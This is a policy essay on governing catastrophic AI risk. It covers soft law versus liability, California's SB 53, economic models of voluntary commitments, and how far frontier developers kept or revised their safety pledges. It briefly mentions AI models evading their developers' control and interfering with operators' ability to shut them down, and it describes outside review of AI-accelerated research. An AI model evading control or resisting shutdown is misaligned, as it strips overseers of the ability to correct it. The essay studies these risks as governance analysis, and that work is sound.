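# Voluntary standards, liability and hybrid governance for catastrophic AI risk

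## Soft law, liability and regulation: the basic tools

The governance of catastrophic AI risk consists of the promises, standards, statutes and court-made rules meant to keep the most capable AI systems from killing many people or causing billions of dollars in damage. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that in the United States, this governance rested largely on voluntary commitments until California legislated in 2025. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, published policies, usually called safety frameworks, on which model abilities they regard as dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with frontier AI laws, but those laws still rely heavily on safety frameworks. That leaves the practical question of what makes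 a company keep to a standard when doing so is expensive and no disaster has happened yet.

### Soft law, hard law and hybrids

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, has written much of the literature on soft law for new technologies. Marchant (2019), in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, defined soft law as instruments that set substantive expectations but that government cannot directly enforce. Private standards, codes of conduct, professional guidelines and certification programmes all qualify. Governments often write soft law themselves. A recent example is the accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, which he called "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

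Hard law consists of statutes, regulations and court-made rules backed by penalties, damages or orders. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the largest example in AI. It imposes binding requirements on AI systems according to their risk, and regulators can fine companies that violate those requirements.

In hybrid governance, private bodies write or check the standards, and public law attaches consequences to them. Under California's SB 53, for example, a large developer writes its own safety framework and must publish it and comply with it or face civil penalties. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, an article from George Washington University Law School, proposes a different hybrid, in which the federal government would support industry-run regulatory bodies through conditions on its own purchasing.

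Instruments can move between these categories. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, traces several requirements of the EU's AI Act back to ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote in 2019. Courts can also give a standard legal force without any change to its text. Marchant argues in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that once a set of principles is well established in an industry, a court may hold a company liable for damage that resulted from ignoring them.

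### Rules before harm and rules after it

Licences, mandatory tests and technical standards are *ex ante* tools, meaning they apply before anything has gone wrong. They set out what a company should do, so someone outside the company has to know which precautions are worth taking. Liability is an *ex post* tool. It leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which has to pay damages afterwards if that choice turns out badly.

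The two main forms of liability are negligence and strict liability. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computer network. Under negligence, the hospital has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. The level of precaution the court expects is called the standard of care. A developer that tested its model as thoroughly as a reasonable company would, and still missed the flaw, owes nothing. Under strict liability, the developer pays whether or not it was careful, provided that its model legally counts as a cause of the harm. Courts have traditionally applied strict liability only to a limited range of cases, such as blasting with explosives and some defective products.

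Voluntary standards matter more under negligence than under strict liability, because a court deciding what a reasonable developer would have done will look at what other developers do and what the industry recommends. Under strict liability the court does not have to decide this, but the developer is liable for some accidents that no sensible precaution would have prevented. Causation is hard to establish under both, particularly when a criminal used the model to harm the victim.

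### What counts as catastrophic

California's statute supplies the definition that others have started to copy. Its text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain routes to that toll count. The model must have

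- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, or
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The phrase "single incident" narrows the definition further. Ten thousand separate frauds of $200,000 each add up to $2 billion but would probably fall outside it.

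The threshold is a political choice, and it has changed. An earlier draft of SB 53 set it at more than 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, also started at 100, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amendment then replaced New York's definition with California's, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. Anthropic, a frontier developer, uses the same two figures in its proposed federal bill, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*.

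Researchers often use "catastrophic" for much larger events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, and the experts could read each other's reasons and revise their ratings. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is 20,000 times California's figure for casualties and 100 times its figure for damage. The panel put the chance of such an outcome from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% within five years if nobody adds further AI-specific precautions. That number averages the experts' opinions and is not based on a record of accidents. It also concerns a far worse event than the one that triggers SB 53, so it does not estimate how likely that event is.

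Even at the lower threshold, three features of catastrophic harm weaken the ordinary tools. One is that the loss can exceed everything the company owns. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For the smallest of these, a $1 billion loss is about two years' revenue, and a $100 billion loss is about two centuries' revenue. The richest technology companies could pay $1 billion, but probably none could pay for a million deaths. A defendant that cannot pay what a court might order is judgment-proof, and it has less reason to spend money preventing the part of the loss it would never have to cover.

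The harm also falls mostly on outsiders. Customers can switch developers or write safety terms into their contracts, but someone who catches an engineered virus has no contract with the developer whose model helped design it. The experts in the Saeri study judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, and assigned most of the responsibility for addressing those risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as regulators. Saeri and colleagues call this mismatch a form of moral hazard, in which the people who decide how much risk to take are not the ones who suffer if things go wrong.

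Finally, there may be no earlier accidents to learn from. Air safety rules grew largely out of crash investigations, and motor insurers set prices from millions of past claims. Kolt (2024) argues that high-impact AI risks, which he calls "algorithmic black swans", are hard to predict because technological progress is hard to predict, since a larger model with more training data can gain qualitatively new abilities without warning. Anyone deciding what reasonable care requires, or what an insurance policy should cost, will rely mainly on laboratory tests and conjecture. Smaller incidents help somewhat, but it is unclear how much we can learn from them about rare, large ones.

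### The case for soft law

Defenders of soft law begin by arguing that technology changes faster than legislatures and agencies can respond, which they call the pacing problem. In *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Thierer argues that formal rulemaking takes so long that a rule for one product may be obsolete before the agency finishes it. Congress is slower still. In a 2022 post on the blog Technology Liberation Front, Thierer points to driverless cars, where members of both parties wanted a federal law and people predicted one every year, but none passed. Marchant gives a similar account of nanotechnology. In the mid-2000s he took part in discussions where some participants insisted that only hard law would be adequate, but fifteen years later the United States still had no statute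 specific to the field. Thierer reasonably asks advocates of regulation what their backup plan is if the law never comes.

In a *Dickinson Law Review* article, Tracy Pearl lists six barriers to effective regulation in the United States: the pace of technology, policymakers' limited expertise, regulatory capture (an industry's influence over its own regulator), political gridlock, outdated institutions and the complexity of AI. Limited expertise is an especially serious barrier for frontier models, because the people who know most about how a new model behaves before its release work for the company that trained it.

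Soft law can also influence developers in other countries, where a national agency has no authority. More than 40 countries have endorsed the AI principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2019, as Pasqua notes. Thierer adds that developers can move to whichever country has the lightest rules, so a strict national rule may only relocate the activity. Soft law is also easy to revise, because whoever wrote a code can amend it without a rulemaking procedure. Several codes can also be tried at the same time to find out which works.

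Neither Marchant nor Thierer wants soft law to stand alone. Marchant calls it a second-best solution that is often "the only game in town". Thierer relies on a backstop of existing hard law that applies after the event: consumer protection agencies, product recalls and lawsuits. He prefers this to regulating in advance because it lets a technology develop and shows which problems are real.

Part of this case is now out of date. Marchant expected no comprehensive regulation of AI for some time, except perhaps after a disaster. The EU passed its AI Act five years later without such a disaster, and three US states have since passed frontier AI laws. The latest is the Illinois act reported in Northern Public Radio's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The prediction has been more accurate for the US federal government, which is sticking to self-regulation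 for the major developers, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The bigger weakness, for catastrophic harm, is in Thierer's backstop. Waiting to see which problems are real is sensible when the early harms are small and someone solvent can pay for them. A company can withdraw a biased hiring tool and compensate the applicants it wronged, but it cannot undo a pandemic. Thierer allows that some further advance constraints may eventually become necessary, but his argument and the available evidence are mainly about small harms that can be remedied. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Marchant, in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, catalogued 634 soft-law programmes for AI published between 2001 and 2019. The most common themes were education and job displacement, transparency, and ethics.

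### The objections

The most obvious objection to soft law is that nobody enforces it. Its defenders concede this, and Marchant calls it the approach's Achilles' heel. Only about 30% of the programmes in the Brookings count publicly mention any mechanism for enforcement or implementation, and a mention is not evidence that the mechanism worked. Marchant says that weak enforcement lets irresponsible companies ignore commitments that responsible ones follow, that vague wording makes compliance hard to measure, and that some organisations use a code to appear to address a problem they are ignoring. In passing SB 53, California's legislators found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

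Partial compliance does more damage when the risk is catastrophic. A good privacy code still benefits most customers if eight companies out of ten follow it, but if only eight AI developers out of ten guard against helping people build biological weapons, an attacker can go to one of the other two.

The charge that industry dominates soft law is exaggerated as a general description, since the public sector created 36% of the programmes that Gutierrez and Marchant found. It fits frontier AI much better, because under a purely voluntary framework the developer writes the danger thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether the results permit a release. In a piece for the Carnegie Council, Marchant acknowledges that guidelines work best when every company gains by following them, for instance because doing so makes their products compatible, and that AI often calls for guidelines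 that cut into profits. Delaying a release is a clear example. Pearl lists industry dominance as a drawback of soft law and regulatory capture as a drawback of regulation. The same companies would exert the influence in both cases, so I don't expect this consideration alone to settle the choice between them.

Critics also doubt soft law's legitimacy. In *AI Insurance*, Tournas and Bowman (2021), who favour soft law themselves, report the complaint that token compliance by some firms leaves the market uneven for the rest. Another complaint is that the people who would bear a catastrophe did not choose those who write a company's safety framework and cannot vote them out. Pasqua points out that a company charter cannot define a crime or give a victim a remedy.

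The best reply from defenders of soft law is that bodies other than the state can enforce it. *Soft law 2.0*, an account of the same Arizona State database, recommends building incentives into every programme from the start, for example by making insurance cover, grant funding or publication in leading journals depend on compliance. Marchant's favourite example is stem cell research, where the top journals require authors to show that they followed agreed research standards. This has proved a powerful incentive because scientists badly need to publish and the journals are willing to turn them away. For the same approach to work on a frontier AI developer, the developer would have to need something just as badly from an insurer, a customer or a government that was just as willing to refuse.

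Such repairs tend to lead away from pure soft law. Pearl proposes an International Council on AI Risk with "enforceable soft law mechanisms", which is nearly a contradiction under the usual definition of soft law and is better described as a hybrid. One of Marchant's own later articles is titled *Private Standards as Liability Shields*.

### The main instruments, in order of date

- January 2023: the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.
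- July 2023: seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- September 2023 onwards: frontier developers, beginning with Anthropic, publish safety frameworks.
- May 2024: sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promise to publish frameworks for managing severe risks.
- July 2025: the EU publishes a code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act.
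- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts.
- September 2026: six companies sign the White House accord, whose formal title, Duball reports, is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

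## Why a company keeps or breaks a voluntary commitment

A company that cares only about money keeps a promise when keeping it costs less than breaking it. Economists have studied this choice mostly in pollution control. Companies have signed hundreds of voluntary agreements in that field since the early 1990s (Dawson and Segerson, *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, 2003). Almost none of these agreements are legally binding, so they are a fair comparison for AI companies' promises.

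### The company's calculation

Breaking a promise can cost a company money in two ways. Customers, staff and investors may think worse of it, and legislators may conclude that promises are not enough and pass a law. Neither is certain, so the company has to weigh each loss by its probability. It keeps the promise if

*K* < *d* × *R* + *q* × *L*

where *K* is the cost of keeping the promise, *d* is the chance that someone notices a breach, *R* is the reputational loss if they do, *q* is the amount by which a breach raises the chance of regulation, and *L* is what regulation would cost the company. *K* covers only the effort that goes beyond what the company would do anyway. A developer would run some safety tests without any promise, because customers want a model that works.

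Suppose a developer has promised to finish a set of tests before it releases a model. The tests are running late, and waiting for them would cost $200 million. Outsiders would notice a breach half the time, and the developer would then lose $50 million of business, so the expected reputational loss is $25 million. A breach would also raise the chance of regulation by 10 percentage points, and regulation would cost $1 billion, so the expected regulatory loss is $100 million. Breaking the promise therefore has an expected cost of $125 million and saves $200 million, so the developer releases the model before the tests are finished.

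Now suppose outsiders always notice. The expected reputational loss doubles to $50 million. The chance of regulation probably goes up too, since legislators can't react to a breach they don't know about. If the breach now adds 20 percentage points to that chance, the expected regulatory loss is $200 million and the total is $250 million. The developer therefore waits, even though the penalties are the same size as before.

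Most of the deterrence here comes from the threat of a law. Reputation alone never contributes more than $50 million, a quarter of what deterrence would require. The threat of a law works only if the company's own conduct affects how likely that law is. A company that expects a law whatever it does, or thinks legislators will never act, has nothing further to fear from them if it breaks its commitment. The US federal government's current preference for self-regulation probably makes *q* smaller.

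Time weakens the threat further. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, models an agreement that no court will enforce, so that the regulator can respond to a breach only by asking the legislature for a law, which arrives later. A polluter that promised to clean up an amount *B* complies only if

*C*(*B*) ≤ *δ* [*C*(*L*) + *x*(*L*)]

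Here *L* is the amount of cleanup the law would require, *C* is the cost of that cleanup, *x*(*L*) is what the polluter would spend lobbying to soften the law, and *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the polluter gives to future costs. In the AI example, suppose the developer counts a dollar lost when the law arrives as 70 cents today. The $200 million regulatory loss shrinks to $140 million, the total falls to $190 million, and the developer breaks its promise even though everyone is watching. Glachant also points out that a company may sign an agreement it doesn't intend to keep, just to postpone the law.

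### Promises made under threat of a law

The standard model of voluntary agreements comes from Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In this model, a regulator offers a company a deal, and if they fail to agree, there is a fixed probability that the legislature imposes a rule.

A company will agree to a stricter voluntary deal when the law it hopes to avoid is more likely to pass. Suppose the cost of removing pollution, in millions of dollars, is the square of the number of units removed. A law requiring 10 units would cost the company $100 million and has a one-in-four chance of passing. Refusing a voluntary deal therefore costs the company $25 million in expectation, so it will agree to remove up to 5 units, which costs the same. A regulator who waits for the legislature instead gets 2.5 units on average. Any deal between 2.5 and 5 units therefore removes more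 pollution than waiting would on average, at a lower expected cost to the company. If the law's chance of passing rises to 64%, the company will accept up to 8 units.

So the public gains from the agreement if the law was unlikely to pass, and gets a weaker rule if the law would have passed. The public also does badly when the company has most of the bargaining power and can hold out for a deal near the bottom of the range. In a related paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli show that with a single company some mutually beneficial agreement always exists. If legislation is likely enough, the agreement can reach the best level for society, but it may not.

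Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) models companies that clean up on their own initiative, without negotiating a deal. Consumers see this and then decide whether to spend money on organising and lobbying for a stricter rule. If organising is very expensive, consumers will never do it, so companies have no reason to clean up. If it is very cheap, companies may find it too expensive to keep consumers satisfied and stop trying. Companies regulate themselves between these extremes, when a moderate effort is enough to persuade consumers not to organise.

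Maxwell and colleagues find that when this happens, both sides can come out ahead. The public may get a weaker rule than society's ideal, but it avoids the expense of fighting for a stricter one. The result assumes that one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other's works. Two further assumptions fit AI poorly. The first is that the voluntary effort is binding, for instance because a factory builds it into its equipment, whereas an AI developer can rewrite its safety framework. The second is that consumers can judge how much harm remains after that effort, which is difficult for a danger that has never materialised.

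The evidence that companies respond to the threat of regulation is fairly good. US releases of seventeen toxic chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation required it. Maxwell and colleagues compared states and found lower releases where more people belonged to conservation groups, which they used as a measure of the threat. They corrected statistically for the possibility that heavy pollution drives people to join such groups. They also suspect that a federal requirement to publish data on toxic releases, in force from 1987, made the threat stronger in most states. That would be the effect of raising *d* in the calculation above. *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation* also found that the threat of regulation cut emissions significantly, while voluntary commitments did little to reduce them.

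A voluntary effort can also weaken the threat of legislation that produced it. In the model in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010), the regulator chooses how hard to push for a law. Once a company has acted on its own, the regulator has less to gain from a law and pushes less. If the regulator then negotiates an agreement, its position is weaker, and society ends up worse off than if the company had done nothing at first. If the regulator can only legislate, the early effort makes society better off. Self-regulation makes no difference to welfare when the regulator can affect the strictness of the law but not its chance of passing.

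People seem to react as these models assume. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which relatively modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking stricter environmental regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. It is less clear whether the public usually loses as a result. In *Aspects of the political economy of environmental voluntary agreements*, Hansen (2005) reviewed case studies and found signs that governments often use agreements to shift responsibility onto industry, though he calls the findings inconclusive. His model predicts that agreements used this way produce worse environmental results than regulation would have.

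### What competitors do

So far the cost of waiting has been a fixed $200 million. In practice it depends on what rivals do in the meantime.

Suppose two developers, A and B, have both promised to delay a release. If both wait, each earns $600 million. If only one releases early, it takes some of the other's customers and earns $800 million, while the other earns $300 million. If both release early, neither gets a lead, the rushed products put some customers off, and each earns $450 million. A developer that releases early also faces the $125 million expected penalty from the first example. The payoffs after subtracting this penalty are as follows, in millions of dollars, with A's first.

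| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 600, 600 | 300, 675 |
| **A releases early** | 675, 300 | 325, 325 |

Suppose companies A and B have each promised not to release early. If B waits, A earns $75 million more by releasing early. If B releases early, A still earns $25 million more by doing the same. B faces the same choices, so both break their promises and earn $325 million each, when they could have earned $600 million each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that AI companies are in one.

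A large enough penalty for releasing removes the dilemma. With a $250 million penalty, if B waits, A makes $550 million by releasing and $600 million by waiting. If B releases, A makes $200 million by releasing and $300 million by waiting. Each developer does better by waiting whatever the other does, so both wait without having to trust each other.

If the penalty is between $150 million and $200 million, each developer instead wants to do the opposite of its rival. Dawson and Segerson analyse a similar case, in which two identical companies each emit 10 units of pollution and will face a tax unless they cut the total to 16. If each cuts 2 units, each earns $96. If one cuts 4 and the other cuts nothing, the first earns $84 and the second $100. If neither cuts, the tax leaves each with $64. In equilibrium, one company makes all the cuts, because $84 is better than $64, and the other free-rides,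 benefiting without sharing the cost. The industry still meets its target. A stricter target of 12 units makes the agreement more fragile and may prevent it from starting, because a company that cuts alone would earn $36, exactly what it would earn under the tax.

The reassuring part of this result doesn't carry over well to AI. One company can remove pollution that another should have removed, but a developer can't make up for a rival's release of an untested model by testing its own model for twice as long.

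**Shared reputation** weakens a company's incentive to keep a commitment, but gives other companies a reason to monitor it. Suppose an early release costs the industry $200 million in lost public trust. If the company responsible bears the whole loss, it wipes out the gain from releasing early. If ten companies share the loss equally, the one responsible loses only $20 million. The other nine lose $180 million in total, which gives companies a reason to watch each other and to fund a monitor, as US nuclear operators did after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects an AI accident like Three Mile Island to damage the whole industry's reputation, and lists this among the collective action problems that distort how much care developers take.

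**Having only a few large players** makes restraint easier to sustain. Each bears more of any shared loss, can keep track of the others, and expects to deal with them again. In the table, a developer that breaks a mutual promise gains $75 million once. If its rival then stops waiting too, the developer loses $275 million in every later round, so breaking the promise is worthwhile only for a company that puts little weight on the future or expects the contest to end soon. Maxwell and colleagues find that companies can forestall a law in more circumstances when they coordinate their voluntary efforts, and they argue that antitrust policy should allow this. Safety research is largely an upfront cost, so a company with a bigger market share gets more back from it. But the evidence is mixed. Trout cites a study that found more investment in pollution control in concentrated industries, and later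 work that contradicts it.

**A non-signatory** can remove A's reasons to keep its commitment. If B never promised anything and releases as soon as it can, only the right-hand column of the table applies, and there A is $25 million better off releasing early. Repetition doesn't help, because A can't threaten to stop cooperating with a company that never cooperated. Dawson and Segerson quote a European survey of voluntary agreements which found a lot of free riding by small and medium-sized companies. The survey concluded that this might not affect the environmental results much but could endanger the agreement itself. In AI, a small company outside the agreement could also affect the results if its models had dangerous capabilities.

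These payoffs assume that both developers always survive. Trout describes the frontier AI industry as an existential race for market share, and draws on a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric in which a company can fail either because its profits are too low or because an accident ruins it. Precautions raise costs, which makes the first kind of failure more likely, but they make the second less likely. A company that mainly fears accidents may take more care than is efficient, while one that mainly fears losing to competitors takes too little, even less than its inability to pay for a disaster would predict. The model assumes that a company's possible profits cluster around a single most likely value. If a developer bets everything on one new model, its possible outcomes are closer to either great success or ruin. This complicates the predictions, but Evans and Gilpatric expect the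 broad pattern to hold. Studies have found less safe products or more workplace injuries at companies with low operating margins, although tight budgets alone might explain that.

### Why reputation is a weak check on rare disasters

Reputation works best when customers can learn from experience which companies are careful. Passengers would soon avoid an airline that lost a plane every year. But when catastrophes are rare, a clean record is weak evidence that an AI developer is careful. Suppose a careless developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. The careless developer has about a 95% chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe, and the careful one has about a 99.5% chance. Someone who initially thought a given developer equally likely to be either would, after five clean years, put the chance that it is the careful one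 at just over 51%, even though the careless one is ten times as dangerous.

Customers do little to punish the carelessness that leads to a catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall on outsiders. Trout contrasts this with accidents that harm a company's own customers, who will pay less for a product they expect to injure them, or buy another, even if nobody sues.

Reputational losses, like court-ordered damages, stop growing once a company has lost everything. The people running the company may also underestimate the danger. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry with many venture-backed startups.

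Much of reputation's effect also comes after a failure, when survivors change suppliers and governments change the rules. Wildeford gives the example of the Austin Dam in Pennsylvania, whose 1911 collapse killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. A large enough AI disaster might leave no opportunity to make such changes.

Outsiders can punish a company for conduct they can see before any accident, such as releasing a model without the test results it promised to publish. To do so, they need a promise specific enough that they can tell when the company has broken it, and they must keep checking after the publicity fades. Wildeford observes that companies often make bold ethical commitments under public scrutiny and quietly retreat when their interests change, as Google did in 2025 when it dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

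## How far AI companies have kept their safety commitments

### The 2023 White House commitments

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made the same eight promises to the White House. They included testing their models for dangerous abilities with help from outsiders, sharing information about risks, guarding unreleased models against theft and reporting publicly on what each model could do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored how far each company had kept them.

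The vague wording made scoring difficult. In one passage the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which nobody could mark as kept or broken. Wang and colleagues therefore split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, and set criteria for each. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator describes. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses didn't count.

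The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13% (four). The six highest scores went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. All six had also signed in the first round, so the study can't separate the effects of joining the forum, signing early, and having more money and staff.

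At least one company earned full marks on six of the eight commitments. The companies did badly on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards, so this commitment matters more than most for preventing catastrophic harm. Together the companies earned 8 of a possible 48 points on it, an average of 17%. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points, while the other eleven, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

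A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company protected its weights. The company may have protected them anyway, and it has good reason to keep the details of its security from thieves. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. Some low-scoring companies also hardly develop models of their own, so they have few weights to steal.

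The scores can also be too generous. A company that describes a programme for detecting disloyal employees gets the point even if the programme wouldn't catch anyone, or if the company would have run it without any promise. The 53% is therefore best read as the share of promises that an outsider could confirm from the companies' own documents. For the rest, the public couldn't distinguish a company that complied quietly from one that did nothing, so a breach is less likely to damage a company's reputation.

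Average company scores for disclosure on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project whose first edition inspired the White House study's method, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The questions and the set of companies changed between those editions, so part of the drop may come from a harder test. The index also measures openness in general, not whether companies kept their White House promises.

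### The Seoul commitments

In 2023 the companies had mostly promised to test and report. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would state the level at which a model's risks became intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. Four more companies signed later, for a total of twenty.

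Anthropic and OpenAI already had safety frameworks, and Google DeepMind published one a few days before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last days before the Paris summit. Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft by the Paris deadline. The draft applied to future models, and xAI promised a final version within three months. It missed its own deadline in May 2025 without public explanation and published the final version in August.

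METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025. All twelve had signed the commitments in Seoul or joined later. The other eight signatories, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China, were not on the list. That is a compliance rate of 60% on the easiest part of the promise, since a company gives up little by publishing a framework compared with delaying a product to comply with it.

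Companies have also been late to publish the documents that show how they tested a particular model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental, although the public could already use it. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card the following month. Both model cards came out too late to influence the decision to release.

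### What the companies changed in their frameworks

In the most important changes to their frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all made at least some of their safeguards depend on how careful their competitors are.

Anthropic made the strongest original promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The third version, of February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise and separated the measures Anthropic would take alone from those it recommended to the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the world could end up less safe. It also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that no company could meet some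 of the strictest security requirements alone. In return, Anthropic promised regular public reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some circumstances.

Anthropic made an earlier, smaller change in May 2025, days before it released Claude Opus 4. Its promise to protect model weights from theft no longer covered theft by employees who already had access to the systems that process the weights.

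OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the new version, it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Outsiders can at least check for the announcement. OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as one of the dangerous abilities it tracks under the framework, and said it would handle that risk through its rules for how models behave and how customers may use them.

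**Google DeepMind** wrote in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopted the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because society is effectively protected only if all the relevant companies provide that protection. Google also tightened its framework in September 2025. It added harmful manipulation to the abilities it tracks, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own list, and addressed models that might interfere with their operators' ability to shut them down.

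**Meta**, in its February 2025 framework, promised to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" risk level and to withhold one that reached its "high" level. But a model counts as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. Meta reasons that a model adds little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. This is sensible if they can get it from a textbook, but if they get it from a competitor's careless release, the condition has much the same effect as OpenAI's clause, because each new dangerous model makes the next one easier to justify.

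**xAI** made some unusually specific numerical commitments in August 2025. One was that a model should lie less than half the time on MASK, a public test of honesty. Anyone can run the test, so outsiders can verify this commitment more easily than most of the others, but a model that lies 49% of the time would still meet it.

The argument about competitors is strong because, as in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a company that stops alone may lose customers without making anyone safer. However, if every developer makes its safeguards depend on everyone else's, the least careful one can loosen the standard for all of them. The developer that wants to release a model also decides whether its competitors' conduct justifies weaker safeguards. A framework with such a clause still guards against carelessness, but it offers much less protection in a close race, when the pressure to cut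 safety work is greatest.

### Anthropic's risk reports under outside review

Anthropic's 2026 policy replaced a firm promise with more disclosure, which makes the accuracy of that disclosure important. The company's first risk report, of February 2026, argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR access to additional private material, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim. In May, METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to change the public report along the lines that the update anticipated. METR had no power to compel changes, but its review led Anthropic to reconsider a published safety argument.

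In August 2026, Anthropic published a second report, which runs to 186 pages and covers February to July 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) recounts that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in its classifiers, the automatic filters meant to catch dangerous requests. Anthropic also raised its past assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. No outsider was in a position to spot this failure. It also shows a limit of the incentives discussed in the previous section, since a larger penalty doesn't deter a breach that the company doesn't know about.

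The more contentious part of the report concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. When a developer's models help build their successors, the new models may have dangerous abilities before the developer has safeguards ready. Anthropic's policy therefore includes a threshold for this speed-up, which applies if the company either observes it or expects it.

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR also read a private version, which was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said that an overall speed-up above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading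 indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

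METR estimated in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and reports METR's view that AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. With a range that wide, nobody could have shown in August whether Anthropic was above or below 2. Anthropic's published wording was consistent with its best estimate but left out the uncertainty, which readers needed to judge whether the company was close to its own threshold.

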